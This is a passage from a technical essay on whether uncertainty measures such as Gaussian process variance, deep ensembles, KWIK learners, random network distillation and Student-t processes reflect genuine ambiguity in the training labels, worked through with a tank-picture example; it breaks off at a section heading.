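| 1, 1 | 0.2 | At or below 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

When the two training labels are 0 and 1, the new input is as uncertain as it was before training, but when they are equal, no uncertainty remains. Every row has the same inputs, so premise 2 is true here, and no quantity computed from the inputs alone can distinguish the rows.

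Under the uniform prior over thresholds, the label at x has mean x, and the labels at x and x′ have covariance min(x, x′) − xx′. A Gaussian process with this mean and kernel gives v(0.5) = 0.15 for every labelling. Its posterior mean is the average of the two training labels, which agrees with the probabilities in the table, but its variance is wrong in every row. The value 0.15 is the average of the true variances weighted by the probability of each labelling, which is 0.6 × 0.25.

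The residual, f(0.5) minus the average of the two labels, is ½ or −½ when the labels are 0 and 1, and 0 when they are equal. It is uncorrelated with the labels, but its size depends on them. The proof in the previous section needs Gaussian distributions to rule out this dependence.

A similar relation holds for any prior with known means and covariances. The formula for v(x) always gives the average squared error of the best linear prediction, and the true posterior mean predicts at least as well on average. So v(x) is at least as large as the true posterior variance averaged over the possible labellings, and the two are equal when the true posterior mean is linear in the labels, as it is here. In the threshold example, v(x) is the ambiguity to expect before seeing the labels.

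### The tank pictures under different hypothesis classes

Each picture in the tank example can be written as a pair (type, brightness). The training pictures are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the test picture, the Soviet tank under cloud, is (1, −1). Labelling A assigns +1 to the first training picture and −1 to the second, while labelling B assigns +1 to both.

Suppose the hypothesis class contains four rules: answer with the tank type, answer with the brightness, always answer +1, and always answer −1. Under A, the type rule and the brightness rule both fit but disagree about the test picture. Under B, only "always +1" fits, so the answer for the test picture is +1. A system with this class should ask for help under A but not under B.

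Compare this with a Gaussian process whose kernel is k = 1 + tt′ + bb′. It describes functions of the form c + αt + βb, where c, α and β have independent standard Gaussian priors, and all four rules are special cases. The kernel value of the test picture with itself is 3, and with each training picture it is 1. Between the two training pictures it is −1, and each of them has a prior variance of 3. Without noise, both weights are ½, and

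v = 3 − (½ + ½) = 2

The mean at the test picture is 0 under A and 1 under B, but the variance is 2 under both. Tank type and brightness always agree in the training pictures, so the labels determine c and α + β but give no information about α − β. The value at the test picture is c + (α − β), so its variance stays at 2, the prior variance of α − β.

The high variance under B is a false alarm if we consider only the four rules, but it is correct for the kernel's own class of functions. Labelling B fixes c = 1 and α + β = 0. One solution is α = β = 0, which is the rule "always +1". Another is α = −1 and β = 1, which fits equally well because the effects of type and brightness cancel in every training picture, but it gives −1 at the test picture.

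Such a cancellation seems contrived for tanks, but it would be less so in medicine. If some patients on a ward take two drugs, the rest take neither, and all have the same blood pressure, it may be that neither drug affects it, or that one raises it as much as the other lowers it. Someone deciding whether to stop one of the drugs might well want to check which is true.

The Gaussian process can't express the assumption that only one feature matters. If we add the opposites of the type and brightness rules to the original four and make all six rules equally likely, the covariance between the labels of two pictures is (1 + tt′ + bb′)/3, which is the same kernel divided by three. A world in which exactly one feature determines the answer can therefore have the same covariances as one in which every feature contributes a little. Under the six rules, the variance of the test label is 1 under A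 and 0 under B. The Gaussian process with the matching kernel gives 2/3 for both, which is again the average over all labellings. A mixture of several kernels, one for each feature, can express the assumption, and its uncertainty does depend on the labels.

A wider class of yes-or-no rules can also make the alarm under B correct. Adding the match rule, "+1 if type and brightness match, −1 if they differ", and its opposite brings the total to eight. Under B, the match rule and "always +1" then both fit the training data but give the test picture opposite labels.

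| Hypothesis class | What fits under A | What fits under B | When the test picture is undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rules | Type, brightness | Always +1 | Under A only |
| Eight rules | Type, brightness | Always +1, match | Under A and B |
| c + αt + βb | c = 0 and α + β = 1 | c = 1 and α + β = 0 | Under A and B |

With eight rules, every possible labelling of the training pictures leaves exactly two rules, and these disagree about the test picture. This is because the product of any two of the eight rules is also one of the eight. When the labelling changes, multiplying every surviving rule by one fixed rule gives the new version space, and two rules that disagreed about a picture before the multiplication still disagree about it afterwards. Linear functions have the same property under addition, which is why changing the labels only shifted the line of weights in the network example.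 The six rules lack the property because the product of the type and brightness rules is the match rule, which isn't among them.

A more expressive hypothesis class doesn't necessarily make ambiguity depend more on the labels. If the class contains every possible rule, the labels of the training pictures never constrain the label of any other picture, so an input is undecided exactly when it is new.

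### Learners that know what they know

The network example comes from a theory of learning that Li and colleagues call "knows what it knows", or KWIK. An adversary picks a target function from a hypothesis class that the learner knows, then presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner must either make a prediction or output "I don't know". The run fails if any prediction falls outside a fixed tolerance, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit. After each "I don't know", the learner receives the label, which may be noisy. The number of "I don't know" outputs must stay below a bound, however long the run lasts.

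The network shows why such a learner is useful. The agent's first trip, along the middle path, cost 13, and the weights (1, 1, 1) fit everything it saw there. An agent that settled on those weights would estimate a cost of 14 for the top path and never try it, although the true cost is 12. A KWIK learner detects that the top path contains an edge of unknown cost.

For a finite class with noise-free labels, the learner can keep the whole version space. It makes a prediction if all the surviving hypotheses agree, and otherwise outputs "I don't know" and requests the label. Each requested label eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a class of N hypotheses needs at most N − 1 requests.

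Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One patron starts a fight whenever present, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. Suppose the only patrons are Ann, Bob and Carl, and the learner has seen what happened when Ann and Bob were there without Carl. If there was a fight, Carl must be the peacemaker, so an evening with Ann and Carl will be peaceful. If there wasn't, an evening with Ann and Carl may or may not end in a fight. The learner needs to ask about the second evening only if the first was peaceful, so its decision to ask depends on the first evening's label.

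Disagreement can also depend on the labels when they are numbers rather than yes-or-no answers. In another example, the class contains all straight lines and all functions |x − c|, which give the distance from an unknown point c. The learner observes the value 2 at x = 2 and the value 4 at x = 8. Exactly one function of each type fits, and at x = 1 the line gives 5/3 while the distance function gives 3, so the learner has to ask for the value there. If the second value had been 8 instead, the line would be x and the distance function |x|, and both would give 1. If the class contained only straight lines, any two exact measurements at different inputs would determine the function, so the labels matter here because the class also contains distance functions.

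For linear rules without noise, the learner only checks whether the new input is a weighted sum of earlier inputs, which doesn't require labels. For noisy labels, Li and colleagues refer to an algorithm by Strehl and Littman, in *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm computes two numbers from the earlier inputs and the new one. One is small when the new input can be built from many similar earlier inputs without relying heavily on any of them. The other measures how much of the new input lies in directions that the earlier inputs barely covered. The algorithm outputs "I don't know" if either number is too large. It uses the labels only in the next step, to compute a prediction.

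*Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (Walsh, Szita and colleagues, 2009) gives a later algorithm that comes even closer to using the posterior variance. It keeps the matrix Q = (I + XᵀX)⁻¹, where the rows of X are the inputs for which it has received labels, and outputs "I don't know" if the length of Qx reaches a threshold. Q is the posterior covariance of the weights in Bayesian linear regression with a standard Gaussian prior and a noise variance of 1, so the posterior variance is v(x) = xᵀQx. For inputs of length at most 1, as the algorithm requires, the length of Qx lies between v(x) and √v(x). The rule for abstaining is therefore almost a limit on posterior variance, and there is a proof that the algorithm's predictions are accurate with high probability.

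The system Taylor and colleagues describe, which asks for help whenever its hypotheses disagree, is a KWIK learner. They and MIRI name small finite classes and low-dimensional linear classes as the cases where KWIK learning is known to work. The two cases differ on premise 2, because disagreement between hypotheses depends on the labels in finite classes such as the bar example, but only on the inputs in linear classes.

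Reading the labels can greatly reduce the number a learner has to request. With 20 patrons in the bar, there are 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner needs at most 379 labels. An algorithm that memorises answers and asks about every new group of patrons might need more than a million. But the size of the reduction depends on the class of hypotheses. Li and colleagues point out that for rules of the form "yes if all of these conditions hold", the number of requests can grow exponentially with the number of possible conditions, even though a learner allowed to make mistakes would make only a few.

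The guarantees also assume that the true rule is in the class. Suppose the true rule for the tank pictures is the match rule, and the training labels are +1 and +1, as under B. A learner with the original four rules wrongly predicts +1 for the Soviet tank under cloud without asking for its label. A learner with the linear class c + αt + βb asks for the label and receives −1. Its three exact labels now determine its three weights, so it asks for no more. For an American tank in the sun, it predicts 3 with a posterior variance of 0, but the correct label is −1.

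## Infinitely wide neural networks and their ensembles

Deep ensembles are a common way to estimate a neural network's uncertainty. An ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starts, and the spread of their predictions at a new input serves as the uncertainty. In the idealised case where the networks are infinitely wide and learn by gradient descent on squared error, the spread has a formula that doesn't include the labels. We can therefore use this case to check whether disagreement among networks that all fit the labels is a sign that several explanations of the labels remain.

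### A random network as a Gaussian process

Take a network with one hidden layer of M units. Unit j computes the dot product of the input with a weight vector uⱼ, then passes the result on if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise. This rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The output is a weighted sum over the units:

f(x) = √(2/M) · Σⱼ wⱼ max(0, uⱼ·x)

Before training, all the weights are independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The output at any input is then a sum of M independent terms with mean zero, and the factor √(2/M) keeps its variance constant as M grows. By the central limit theorem, the sum becomes Gaussian as M goes to infinity. The same holds for any weighted combination of the outputs at several inputs, because that too is a sum over the M units. The outputs at any finite set of inputs are therefore jointly Gaussian, so the infinitely wide random network is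 a Gaussian process. Researchers call it the neural network Gaussian process, or NNGP. Its kernel is

k(x, x′) = 2 E[max(0, u·x) max(0, u·x′)] = (|x| |x′| / π) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

where E is the average over random weight vectors u and θ is the angle between the two inputs.

Radford Neal proved the result for one hidden layer in the 1990s, and two groups extended it to deeper networks in 2018. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves it one layer at a time, from the bottom up. If the units of one layer behave like independent draws from a Gaussian process, so do the units of the next layer, because each is a sum of many independent terms. Each layer's kernel is an average computed from the kernel of the layer below. The proof also shows that a network's outputs become independent of one another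 in the limit, even though they share all their hidden layers.

In the tank example, the training pictures are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the test picture is (1, −1). Each picture has a kernel value of 2 with itself. The test picture is at right angles to both training pictures, so its kernel value with each is 2/π, or about 0.64. The two training pictures point in opposite directions, so no hidden unit is active for both, and their kernel value is 0.

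### Training as kernel regression

Gradient descent adjusts every weight in proportion to its effect on the training error. An adjustment that corrects the output at one training input also changes the output elsewhere, and the size of this side effect depends on how similarly the two outputs respond to the weights. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, measures that similarity:

Θ(x, x′) = the sum over all weights of (∂f(x)/∂weight) · (∂f(x′)/∂weight)

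If the loss is half the sum of squared errors and the steps are very small, the output at any input x changes with training time τ according to

df(x)/dτ = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

In a network of ordinary size, Θ depends on the random starting weights and changes as they move. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler found in 2018 that both complications disappear at infinite width. With so many weights contributing, each one has to move only a vanishing distance to fit the data, and Θ settles to a fixed value that depends only on the two inputs and the architecture. For the network above it is

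Θ(x, x′) = k(x, x′) + x·x′ (π − θ)/π

The output weights wⱼ contribute the term k(x, x′), and the hidden weights uⱼ contribute the rest.

With Θ fixed, the equation is linear and has an exact solution. The errors at the training inputs decay exponentially to zero. Write f₀ for the random function that the network computes before training, f₀(X) for the column of its values at the training inputs, G for the matrix of NTK values between training inputs, and gₓ for the column of NTK values between x and the training inputs. After training,

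f∞(x) = f₀(x) + aᵀ(y − f₀(X)), with a = G⁻¹gₓ

The trained network is its random starting function plus a kernel regression on that function's errors. The derivation assumes that G is invertible and that every training step uses the whole training set.

### What the members of an ensemble disagree about

Rearranging the solution separates the part that depends on the labels from the part that depends on the random start:

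f∞(x) = aᵀy + [f₀(x) − aᵀf₀(X)]

The first term is the same for every member of the ensemble. The bracket differs between members and has mean zero, so the ensemble's mean is aᵀy. Its variance is that of the bracket:

variance = k(x, x) − 2aᵀkₓ + aᵀKa

where kₓ and K hold NNGP kernel values. The covariance between predictions at two inputs has the same form and doesn't depend on the labels either. All the disagreement comes from the random starts. Training removes it at the training inputs, and elsewhere it removes as much as a kernel regression can predict from the values there.

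Stopping training early, at any fixed time, doesn't change this. The solution has the same structure, with a replaced by different weights that also depend only on the inputs. But if someone stops training when held-out error is lowest, the labels affect the variance by determining the stopping time.

The variance formula resembles a Gaussian process posterior variance but generally isn't one, because it mixes two kernels. The random starts vary according to the NNGP kernel, while the regression weights a come from the NTK. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) builds on earlier work by Lee and colleagues, who noticed the mismatch and pointed out one way around it. If gradient descent trains only the output weights, the NTK reduces to the NNGP kernel k, and each trained network is an exact draw from the NNGP posterior. The drawback is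 that the hidden layers stay as they were at the random start.

He and colleagues instead change the starting function, so that all layers can be trained. The NTK, Θ, equals k plus a contribution from the weights before the output layer, and the random starting function lacks the variance corresponding to that contribution. To supply it, they draw a second set of random weights, set its output weights to zero, and compute how fast the network's output at each input would change if its starting weights moved in that direction. This rate of change is a random function whose covariance at infinite width is exactly Θ − k. They add it to the network and keep it fixed during training. The combined starting function has covariance Θ, so the prior and the regression weights come from the same kernel, and each trained member is an exact draw from the posterior of a Gaussian process with the NTK as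 its prior kernel. For noisy labels, they also add fresh noise to each member's labels and a penalty on the distance between the weights and their starting values.

The table compares the three ensembles on the tank pictures. As before, labelling A is for "Is this a Soviet tank?" and labelling B is for "Does this contain a tank?".

| Infinite ensemble | Mean under A | Mean under B | Variance under A and B |
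|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer trained | 0 | 0.64 | 1.59 |
| All layers trained | 0 | 0.32 | 1.70 |
| All layers trained, frozen function added | 0 | 0.32 | 3.80 |

He and colleagues prove that the variances always come in this order. Among all weighted sums of the training values, the NNGP posterior uses the one that best predicts the random start, so weights from any other kernel leave at least as much of its variance unexplained. Adding an independent random function while keeping the same weights cannot reduce the variance. A standard ensemble of this kind therefore never has a higher variance than the posterior with the NTK as its prior. He and colleagues acknowledge that whether the extra variance helps depends on the problem, because no real data set matches either prior exactly.

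### The same uncertainty without any labels

Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2019, needs less compute. It has successfully encouraged learning agents to explore unfamiliar situations. RND uses no labels. It trains one network, the predictor, to match the outputs of a frozen random network on the training inputs. The predictor's error on a new input then serves as a measure of novelty.

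Zanger and colleagues show what this error measures when both networks are infinitely wide. The predictor is an ordinary network whose "labels" happen to be the frozen network's outputs, so the solution above applies to it. Let e₀ be the predictor's starting function minus the frozen function. After training, the copying error is

e∞(x) = e₀(x) − aᵀe₀(X)

This is the bracket from the ensemble formula, with e₀ in place of f₀. Since e₀ is the difference between two independent draws from the same Gaussian process, its covariance is 2k. The expected squared copying error is therefore twice the ensemble variance. Zanger and colleagues omit the factor of 2 when they first state the result, but include it in their theorem about finite ensembles. The factor doesn't change how inputs rank by uncertainty.

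That theorem covers networks with K outputs, which are independent at infinite width, so one pair of networks provides K independent copying errors. Half the mean of the squared errors has the same distribution as the sample variance of K + 1 separately trained networks. Both estimates average to the true variance, with a relative standard deviation of √(2/K). This is about 6% for a pair with 512 outputs and 71% for an ensemble of five networks (K = 4).

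In the Bayesian version, the predictor instead learns to copy the function that He and colleagues add to their networks. The copying error then starts with covariance k + (Θ − k) = Θ. After training, it is a draw from the posterior with the NTK as its prior kernel, shifted to have mean zero, and its expected square equals the posterior variance without a factor of 2. Adding such an error to an estimate of the posterior mean gives a sample from the full posterior, and only the network that estimates the mean has to be trained on labels.

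Zanger and colleagues tested the theory at finite width by training networks on 10 inputs drawn from a three-dimensional Gaussian, then comparing the ensembles' variances with the distillation models' copying errors at 5,000 test inputs. Each ensemble had 512 networks, and each distillation model had 512 outputs. The ensembles learned labels equal to the sum of the three coordinates minus twice their product, while the distillation models learned only random functions. As the networks became wider, the average squared difference between the variances and the copying errors fell sharply for both the standard and the Bayesian versions. The training set was tiny, and Zanger and colleagues note that how far the equivalence holds for practical networks whose features change during training remains open.

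In the idealised limit, we can compute the ensemble's uncertainty before labelling any pictures. For the cloudy Soviet tank, the ensemble variance is 1.70 and the expected squared copying error is 3.39, whether the question is about Soviet tanks, tanks in general or something else. If copying error measures only novelty, then so does the ensemble's variance.

The posterior variance also measures a kind of ambiguity. At infinite width, training can reach only functions that depend linearly on the changes in the weights, which form a linear class like the one in the path-cost example. With the NTK as the prior kernel, the posterior variance is positive exactly where the functions in this class that fit the data disagree. But the class is far larger than a short list such as "tank type" and "brightness". Under both labellings, it contains functions that fit the data but disagree about the test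 picture, so the variance doesn't show that labelling B has ruled out both rules on the list.

### Does the variance track novelty?

In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) question whether a variance that ignores the labels is a dependable measure of how unfamiliar an input is. They present this early work, which uses small data sets, as the start of a discussion. They count an input as out-of-distribution if it is unlikely or impossible under the distribution that produced the training inputs.

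For the squared exponential kernel, they give a reason to expect the variance to detect such inputs. The posterior variance can be written as

v(x) = k(x, x) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ)

Here k(x, x) is constant, and each k(x, xᵢ) is a bump centred on a training input. Adding up such bumps is a standard way to estimate a probability density, so v(x) looks roughly like a constant minus the density of the training inputs.

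The analogy is loose, because the coefficients βᵢ(x) vary with x and with the positions of all the training inputs. They can also be negative, although D'Angelo and Henning state that they never are. For example, with length scale 1 and noise-free measurements at 1 and 2, the coefficient of the training input 2 for a new input at 0 is about −0.37. The analogy also fails for repeated noise-free measurements at the same place, which increase the density there but leave v unchanged. D'Angelo and Henning expect the analogy to deteriorate for inputs with many dimensions, such as images.

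They find that the analogy fails altogether for ReLU networks, because the prior variance k(x, x) isn't constant and the kernel doesn't fall steadily with distance. The network from the tank example has no constant terms, so multiplying an input by a positive number c multiplies the output by c. Fitting the picture (1, 1) therefore also fixes the output at (100, 100), and the variance there is zero even though no training input is nearby. The ensemble variance is 1.70 at the test picture but 0.017 at (0.1, −0.1), which lies in the same direction but close to the origin.

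D'Angelo and Henning's networks include constant terms, which weaken this pattern but don't remove it. In one test, they placed 50 training inputs on two concentric rings. The squared exponential kernel gave high uncertainty in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings, but the ReLU networks did not. In another test, on two clusters of points, they sampled the weights of moderately wide networks from an approximate posterior, and these networks behaved much like their infinitely wide counterparts. Replacing the ReLU with a cosine produced a kernel close to the squared exponential, and uncertainty then rose away from the data. The choice of activation function can therefore determine whether the variance detects novel inputs, though people seldom make that choice with novelty in mind.

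In their best-known example, they split the handwritten digits of MNIST into five pairs, such as 0 and 1, and trained a Gaussian process on 1,000 images from one pair at a time, with −1 and +1 as labels. With the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, the most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing, although the training data contained no clothing. In flat slices through the space of images, the images with the lowest uncertainty barely looked like digits.

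However, this compares the worst digit with the worst piece of clothing. D'Angelo and Henning also report how often a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen test digit from the trained pair. A useless detector would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1. The scores below are averages over the five pairs.

| Kernel | Test accuracy | Score for other digits | Score for clothing |
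|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, length scale 1 | 99.4% | 0.85 | 0.893 |
| Squared exponential, length scale 5 | 99.5% | 0.89 | 0.979 |
| Squared exponential, length scale 10 | 99.4% | 0.88 | 0.990 |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 0.88 | 0.995 |

The ReLU kernel separated clothing from digits almost perfectly, slightly better than the squared exponential kernels, for which the density analogy was meant to hold. The pair of images therefore shows a real but rare failure, and the problems on two-dimensional data don't carry over directly to images. Every kernel did worse on the other digits, which look more like the training images. There, the ReLU kernel got the order wrong in about one comparison in nine.

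These scores are posterior standard deviations computed with a fixed kernel, so they don't depend on which digits had which labels. If D'Angelo and Henning had shuffled the training labels at random, the accuracy would have fallen to about 50%, but both columns of scores would have stayed the same.

He and colleagues tested whether the modified ensembles' larger variance helps in practice. They treated classification as regression on numerical labels and then rescaled the predictions into probabilities. They trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST digits and tested them on both digits and letters from the NotMNIST data set, counting every prediction on a letter as an error. Among predictions made with more than 60% confidence, the modified ensembles had an error rate over 15% lower than standard ones, but they made about 0.2% more errors on ordinary digits. The two kinds of ensemble showed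 no clear difference on a harder task, which used photographs of objects for training and house numbers as the unfamiliar images. For predicting flight delays, the modified ensembles were slightly worse on data from soon after the training period but deteriorated less on later data.

### When low variance far from the data is correct

Detecting novel inputs well can also conflict with predicting well. D'Angelo and Henning fitted two Gaussian processes, one with a squared exponential kernel and one with a periodic kernel, to 35 noisy measurements of a sine wave at inputs between 0 and 12.5.

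| Kernel | Mean squared test error | Log of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.029 ± 0.016 | −27.6 ± 0.5 |
| Periodic | 0.014 ± 0.008 | −23.5 ± 0.4 |

The evidence is the probability that a model assigned to the training labels in advance. The test errors vary so much that their ranges overlap, but the evidence distinguishes the kernels more clearly, since it is nearly 60 times higher for the periodic kernel. But that kernel is useless for detecting novel inputs, because its variance is as low far outside the measured range as inside it.

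D'Angelo and Henning describe this as a trade-off between generalising well and detecting unfamiliar inputs. That is fair if the variance is meant to detect novelty. But if it is meant to show where the answer is still uncertain, there is no trade-off in this experiment, because the wave does repeat and the low variance at distant inputs is therefore correct.

They make the same point with a thought experiment. Suppose only two hypotheses are possible, and they give different answers at every input. Data from a small region can then identify the true one, leaving no uncertainty anywhere, even at inputs unlike any in the training set. The tank example under labelling A is the opposite case, because more pictures like the training ones would never separate type from brightness. In both cases, the remaining uncertainty depends on whether the training inputs include a place where the hypotheses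 differ. Distance from the data can't determine this unless the hypotheses are also known.

### Ensembles of random features

The results for infinitely wide networks describe members that differ because their starting functions differ. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study another source of disagreement, the limited number of hidden units in each member. In their models, the hidden weights are random and fixed. Training changes only the output weights, which start at zero, so every member begins as the zero function. Each member has M hidden units, which they call random features, and M is larger than the number n of training inputs. Every member can therefore fit the labels exactly, and does so with the smallest possible output weights.

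Dern and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average prediction of infinitely many such members equals the prediction of a single infinitely wide model. The ensemble variance is then the expected squared difference between the predictions of a finite member and that infinitely wide model. They conclude that this variance measures how much the predictions would change if the model were larger, and that this is not, in general, a Bayesian or standard statistical notion of uncertainty. The variance shrinks towards zero as the members become wider, unlike the variance in the earlier sections.

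In one special case it does have a Bayesian interpretation. If the random features are themselves draws from a Gaussian process with kernel k, the variance is

v(x) · yᵀK⁻¹y / (M − n − 1)

where v(x) is the noise-free Gaussian process posterior variance. The labels appear only in yᵀK⁻¹y, the squared norm of the fitted function, so they scale the variance by the same factor at every input. That quantity also appeared in the version space of functions with limited norm, but there a larger value narrowed the range of possible predictions, while here it widens the spread. For the two-point example with inputs 0.2 and 0.8 and a length scale of 0.3, a model with 103 features has a variance at 0.5 of about 0.0081 when the labels are −1 and +1, and about 0.0062 when both are −1. The difference is in the direction one might hope for, since the first case seems more ambiguous. But doubling every label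 would quadruple the variance, and if every label were 0, all members would predict exactly 0 everywhere and agree perfectly, even about inputs far from the data.

For features of other kinds, the effects of the labels and the test input no longer separate. When M is large, the variance in Dern and colleagues' formula is approximately

(1/M) · E[(φ(x) − bᵀφ_X)² · (φ_XᵀK⁻¹y)²]

Here φ(x) is the value of a random feature at the new input, φ_X is the column of its values at the training inputs, b = K⁻¹kₓ, and E is the average over random features. The factor (φ(x) − bᵀφ_X)² is the squared error in predicting the feature's value at x from its values at the training inputs. The factor (φ_XᵀK⁻¹y)², which depends on the labels, is proportional to the square of the output weight that the feature receives in training. For Gaussian features the two factors are independent, so their averages multiply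 to give the simpler formula. The factors are dependent for ReLU features, because a feature's values at a few training inputs can be enough to determine its hidden weights and therefore its value at every other input.

Dern and colleagues trained 20,000 models, each with 200 ReLU features, on six points. The variance across the models differed substantially from the Gaussian process posterior variance over the range of inputs. They warn against relying on ensemble variance in safety-critical applications or for choosing which data to collect.

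Labels can therefore affect an ensemble's variance even when its features never change, but this doesn't make the variance a measure of ambiguity. For example, an ensemble that uses ReLU features without constant terms could be trained on the same pictures as before to tell whether a tank is Soviet. It could then be tested on two new pictures at medium brightness, a Soviet tank at (1, 0) and an American one at (−1, 0).

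| Labels for the Soviet and American training pictures | Variance at the new Soviet picture | Variance at the new American picture |
|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | 0.46/M | 0.46/M |
| 1, 0 | 0.44/M | 0.03/M |

These are approximations for large M. The Gaussian process posterior variance is the same at both pictures, and so is the ensemble variance when the labels are +1 and −1. If "American" is coded as 0 instead of −1, the features active for the American training picture receive no output weight, so the ensemble members nearly agree about the new American picture. The ensemble variance there falls to about a sixteenth of its value at the Soviet picture, although both codings represent the same answers.

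## Three ways the labels come back in

The proof that the posterior variance doesn't depend on the labels assumes a fixed kernel and Gaussian noise. In practice, people may not know how large the function's values tend to be or which features matter, or they may have only yes-or-no labels. In each case, the labels affect the uncertainty. But as the random-feature ensembles showed, uncertainty can depend on the labels without measuring ambiguity.

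The tank pictures provide a simple test. Tank type and brightness both fit the training labels under labelling A ("Is this a Soviet tank?") but not under labelling B ("Does this contain a tank?"). An uncertainty measure that tracks this ambiguity should therefore be higher for the cloudy Soviet tank under A than under B.

### An unknown scale

Suppose the kernel is right except for an unknown factor c, so the prior covariance is c·k(x, x′). Without noise, c cancels out of the posterior mean but multiplies the posterior variance, which becomes c·v(x). Since we don't know c, we have to average over the values that remain plausible.

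The labels help to estimate c. When c is 1, yᵀK⁻¹y is a sum of n squared independent standard Gaussian variables, so its average is n. In general its average is cn, which makes yᵀK⁻¹y/n an estimate of c. Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, use a prior for c whose mean is 1 and whose parameter ν, a number above 2, expresses how firmly to hold to that value. The variance of f(x) is then

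v(x) · (ν + yᵀK⁻¹y − 2) / (ν + n − 2)

The fraction is a weighted average of the prior guess of 1 (weight ν − 2) and the estimate yᵀK⁻¹y/n (weight n). Averaging over c also gives the function's values a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so this model is a Student-t process. As ν grows, it approaches an ordinary Gaussian process.

The difference is largest for implausible labels, such as the label of 200 in the first example, which had one training input and a new input one unit away. The Gaussian process gave a mean of 110 there with a standard deviation of 0.82. A Student-t process with ν = 5 gives the same mean with a standard deviation of 78. (This counts the noise as part of the kernel, as Shah and colleagues do, so c multiplies the noise too.)

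For the training inputs 0.2 and 0.8 with ν = 5, the variance at 0.5 is about 0.335 if the labels are equal and 0.374 if they are opposite, compared with 0.352 for the Gaussian process. Opposite labels, the case most people would call undecided, now give the higher variance. In the ball of functions with limited norm, they gave the narrower range, because fitting them took a wigglier function, which used up more of the known limit. When the scale is unknown, a wigglier function is instead a sign that the values vary more than expected.

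However, the same fraction multiplies the variance at every input, so the labels can't change which input is the most uncertain. The fraction also fails the tank test. With the kernel 1 + tt′ + bb′ and ν = 5, the variance at the cloudy Soviet tank is 1.4 under A and 1.6 under B, when it should be higher under A. With the squared exponential kernel and a length scale of 1, the order is right, but the values barely differ, at 0.97 and 0.96. The fraction measures how surprising the labels were under the prior. The first kernel makes the values at the two training pictures negatively correlated, so opposite labels are less surprising than equal ones.

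Recoding the answers changes the scale too. Wu (2021), in *Normalization in Gaussian Processes*, proves that if a program fits the output scale and noise level by maximising the evidence, multiplying every label by *a* multiplies the variance by *a*². Coding the answers as ±10 instead of ±1 therefore makes the variance a hundred times larger. That increase is right when lengths are converted from centimetres to millimetres, but recoding the answers doesn't make the tank pictures any more ambiguous.

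Allowing for more general errors in the kernel doesn't necessarily help. Shah and colleagues first derived their process from a prior over the whole kernel, under which each covariance can differ from k in its own way. They then proved that multiplying k by a single unknown factor leads to exactly the same process. The prior over kernels gives no direction of departure from k more weight than another, so it can't encode a suspicion that one particular feature is irrelevant.

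The Student-t process is still useful for estimating how large the errors are likely to be. On daily snowfall in Whistler, Shah and colleagues found similar squared errors for the two processes (10.2 for the Gaussian and 10.5 for the Student-t), but the log-likelihood was 25.7 for the Student-t process and only 4.0 for the Gaussian. Tracey and Wolpert (2018), in *Upgrading from Gaussian Processes to Student's-T Processes*, recommend the Student-t process for aircraft design, where a quantity may vary smoothly until a wing stalls and then change abruptly.

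### An unknown kernel

Uncertainty about which features matter has a different effect, because kernels that use different features can disagree about some inputs and agree about others. Suppose there are several candidate kernels, and that after training the j-th has probability pⱼ. Under that kernel, f(x) has mean mⱼ(x) and variance vⱼ(x). The total variance is

Σⱼ pⱼ vⱼ(x) + Σⱼ pⱼ (mⱼ(x) − m̄(x))²

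where m̄(x) is the average of the means, weighted by pⱼ. The first term is the average variance within the kernels, and the second is the variance between their predictions. Each vⱼ ignores the labels, but the means and the probabilities depend on them.

The kernel 1 + tt′ describes functions of tank type alone, and the kernel 1 + bb′ describes functions of brightness alone. Both are equally likely beforehand, and there is no noise. The cloudy Soviet tank is equivalent to the sunny Soviet tank under the type kernel and to the cloudy American tank under the brightness kernel, so its value is known exactly under either one. The two kernels also give the training pictures the same matrix K, so their evidence is equal for any labels and they remain equally likely.

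| At the cloudy Soviet tank | Labelling A | Labelling B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the type kernel | +1 | +1 |
| Prediction of the brightness kernel | −1 | +1 |
| Variance within kernels | 0 | 0 |
| Variance between kernels | 1 | 0 |
| Variance from one Gaussian process with the average kernel | 1 | 1 |

The variance between kernels passes the test. The last row uses the kernel 1 + (tt′ + bb′)/2, which has the same covariances as the mixture of the two kernels but can't express the assumption that only one of the features matters.

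Asking for the missing label then resolves the ambiguity. If the noise variance is 0.1 and a person labels the cloudy Soviet tank +1 under A, the evidence for the type kernel becomes about 17,000 times that for the brightness kernel. Under B, both kernels predicted that label, so the evidence for them stays equal.

The result depends on which kernels are on the list. Suppose we add 1 + tt′bb′, which describes functions of whether type and brightness match, and keep the noise variance at 0.1. Both training pictures match, so this kernel makes equal labels likely, and under B it receives 67% of the probability. The total variance at the test picture is then 1.58 under B and 1.00 under A. Of the variance under B, 1.38 is within kernels, because the training pictures contain no information about pictures that don't match. As before, this alarm is correct if the match rule is plausible. The split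 between the two terms therefore depends on how we divide the possible functions among kernels, and ambiguity can appear in either term.

### Why picking the best kernel discards the disagreement

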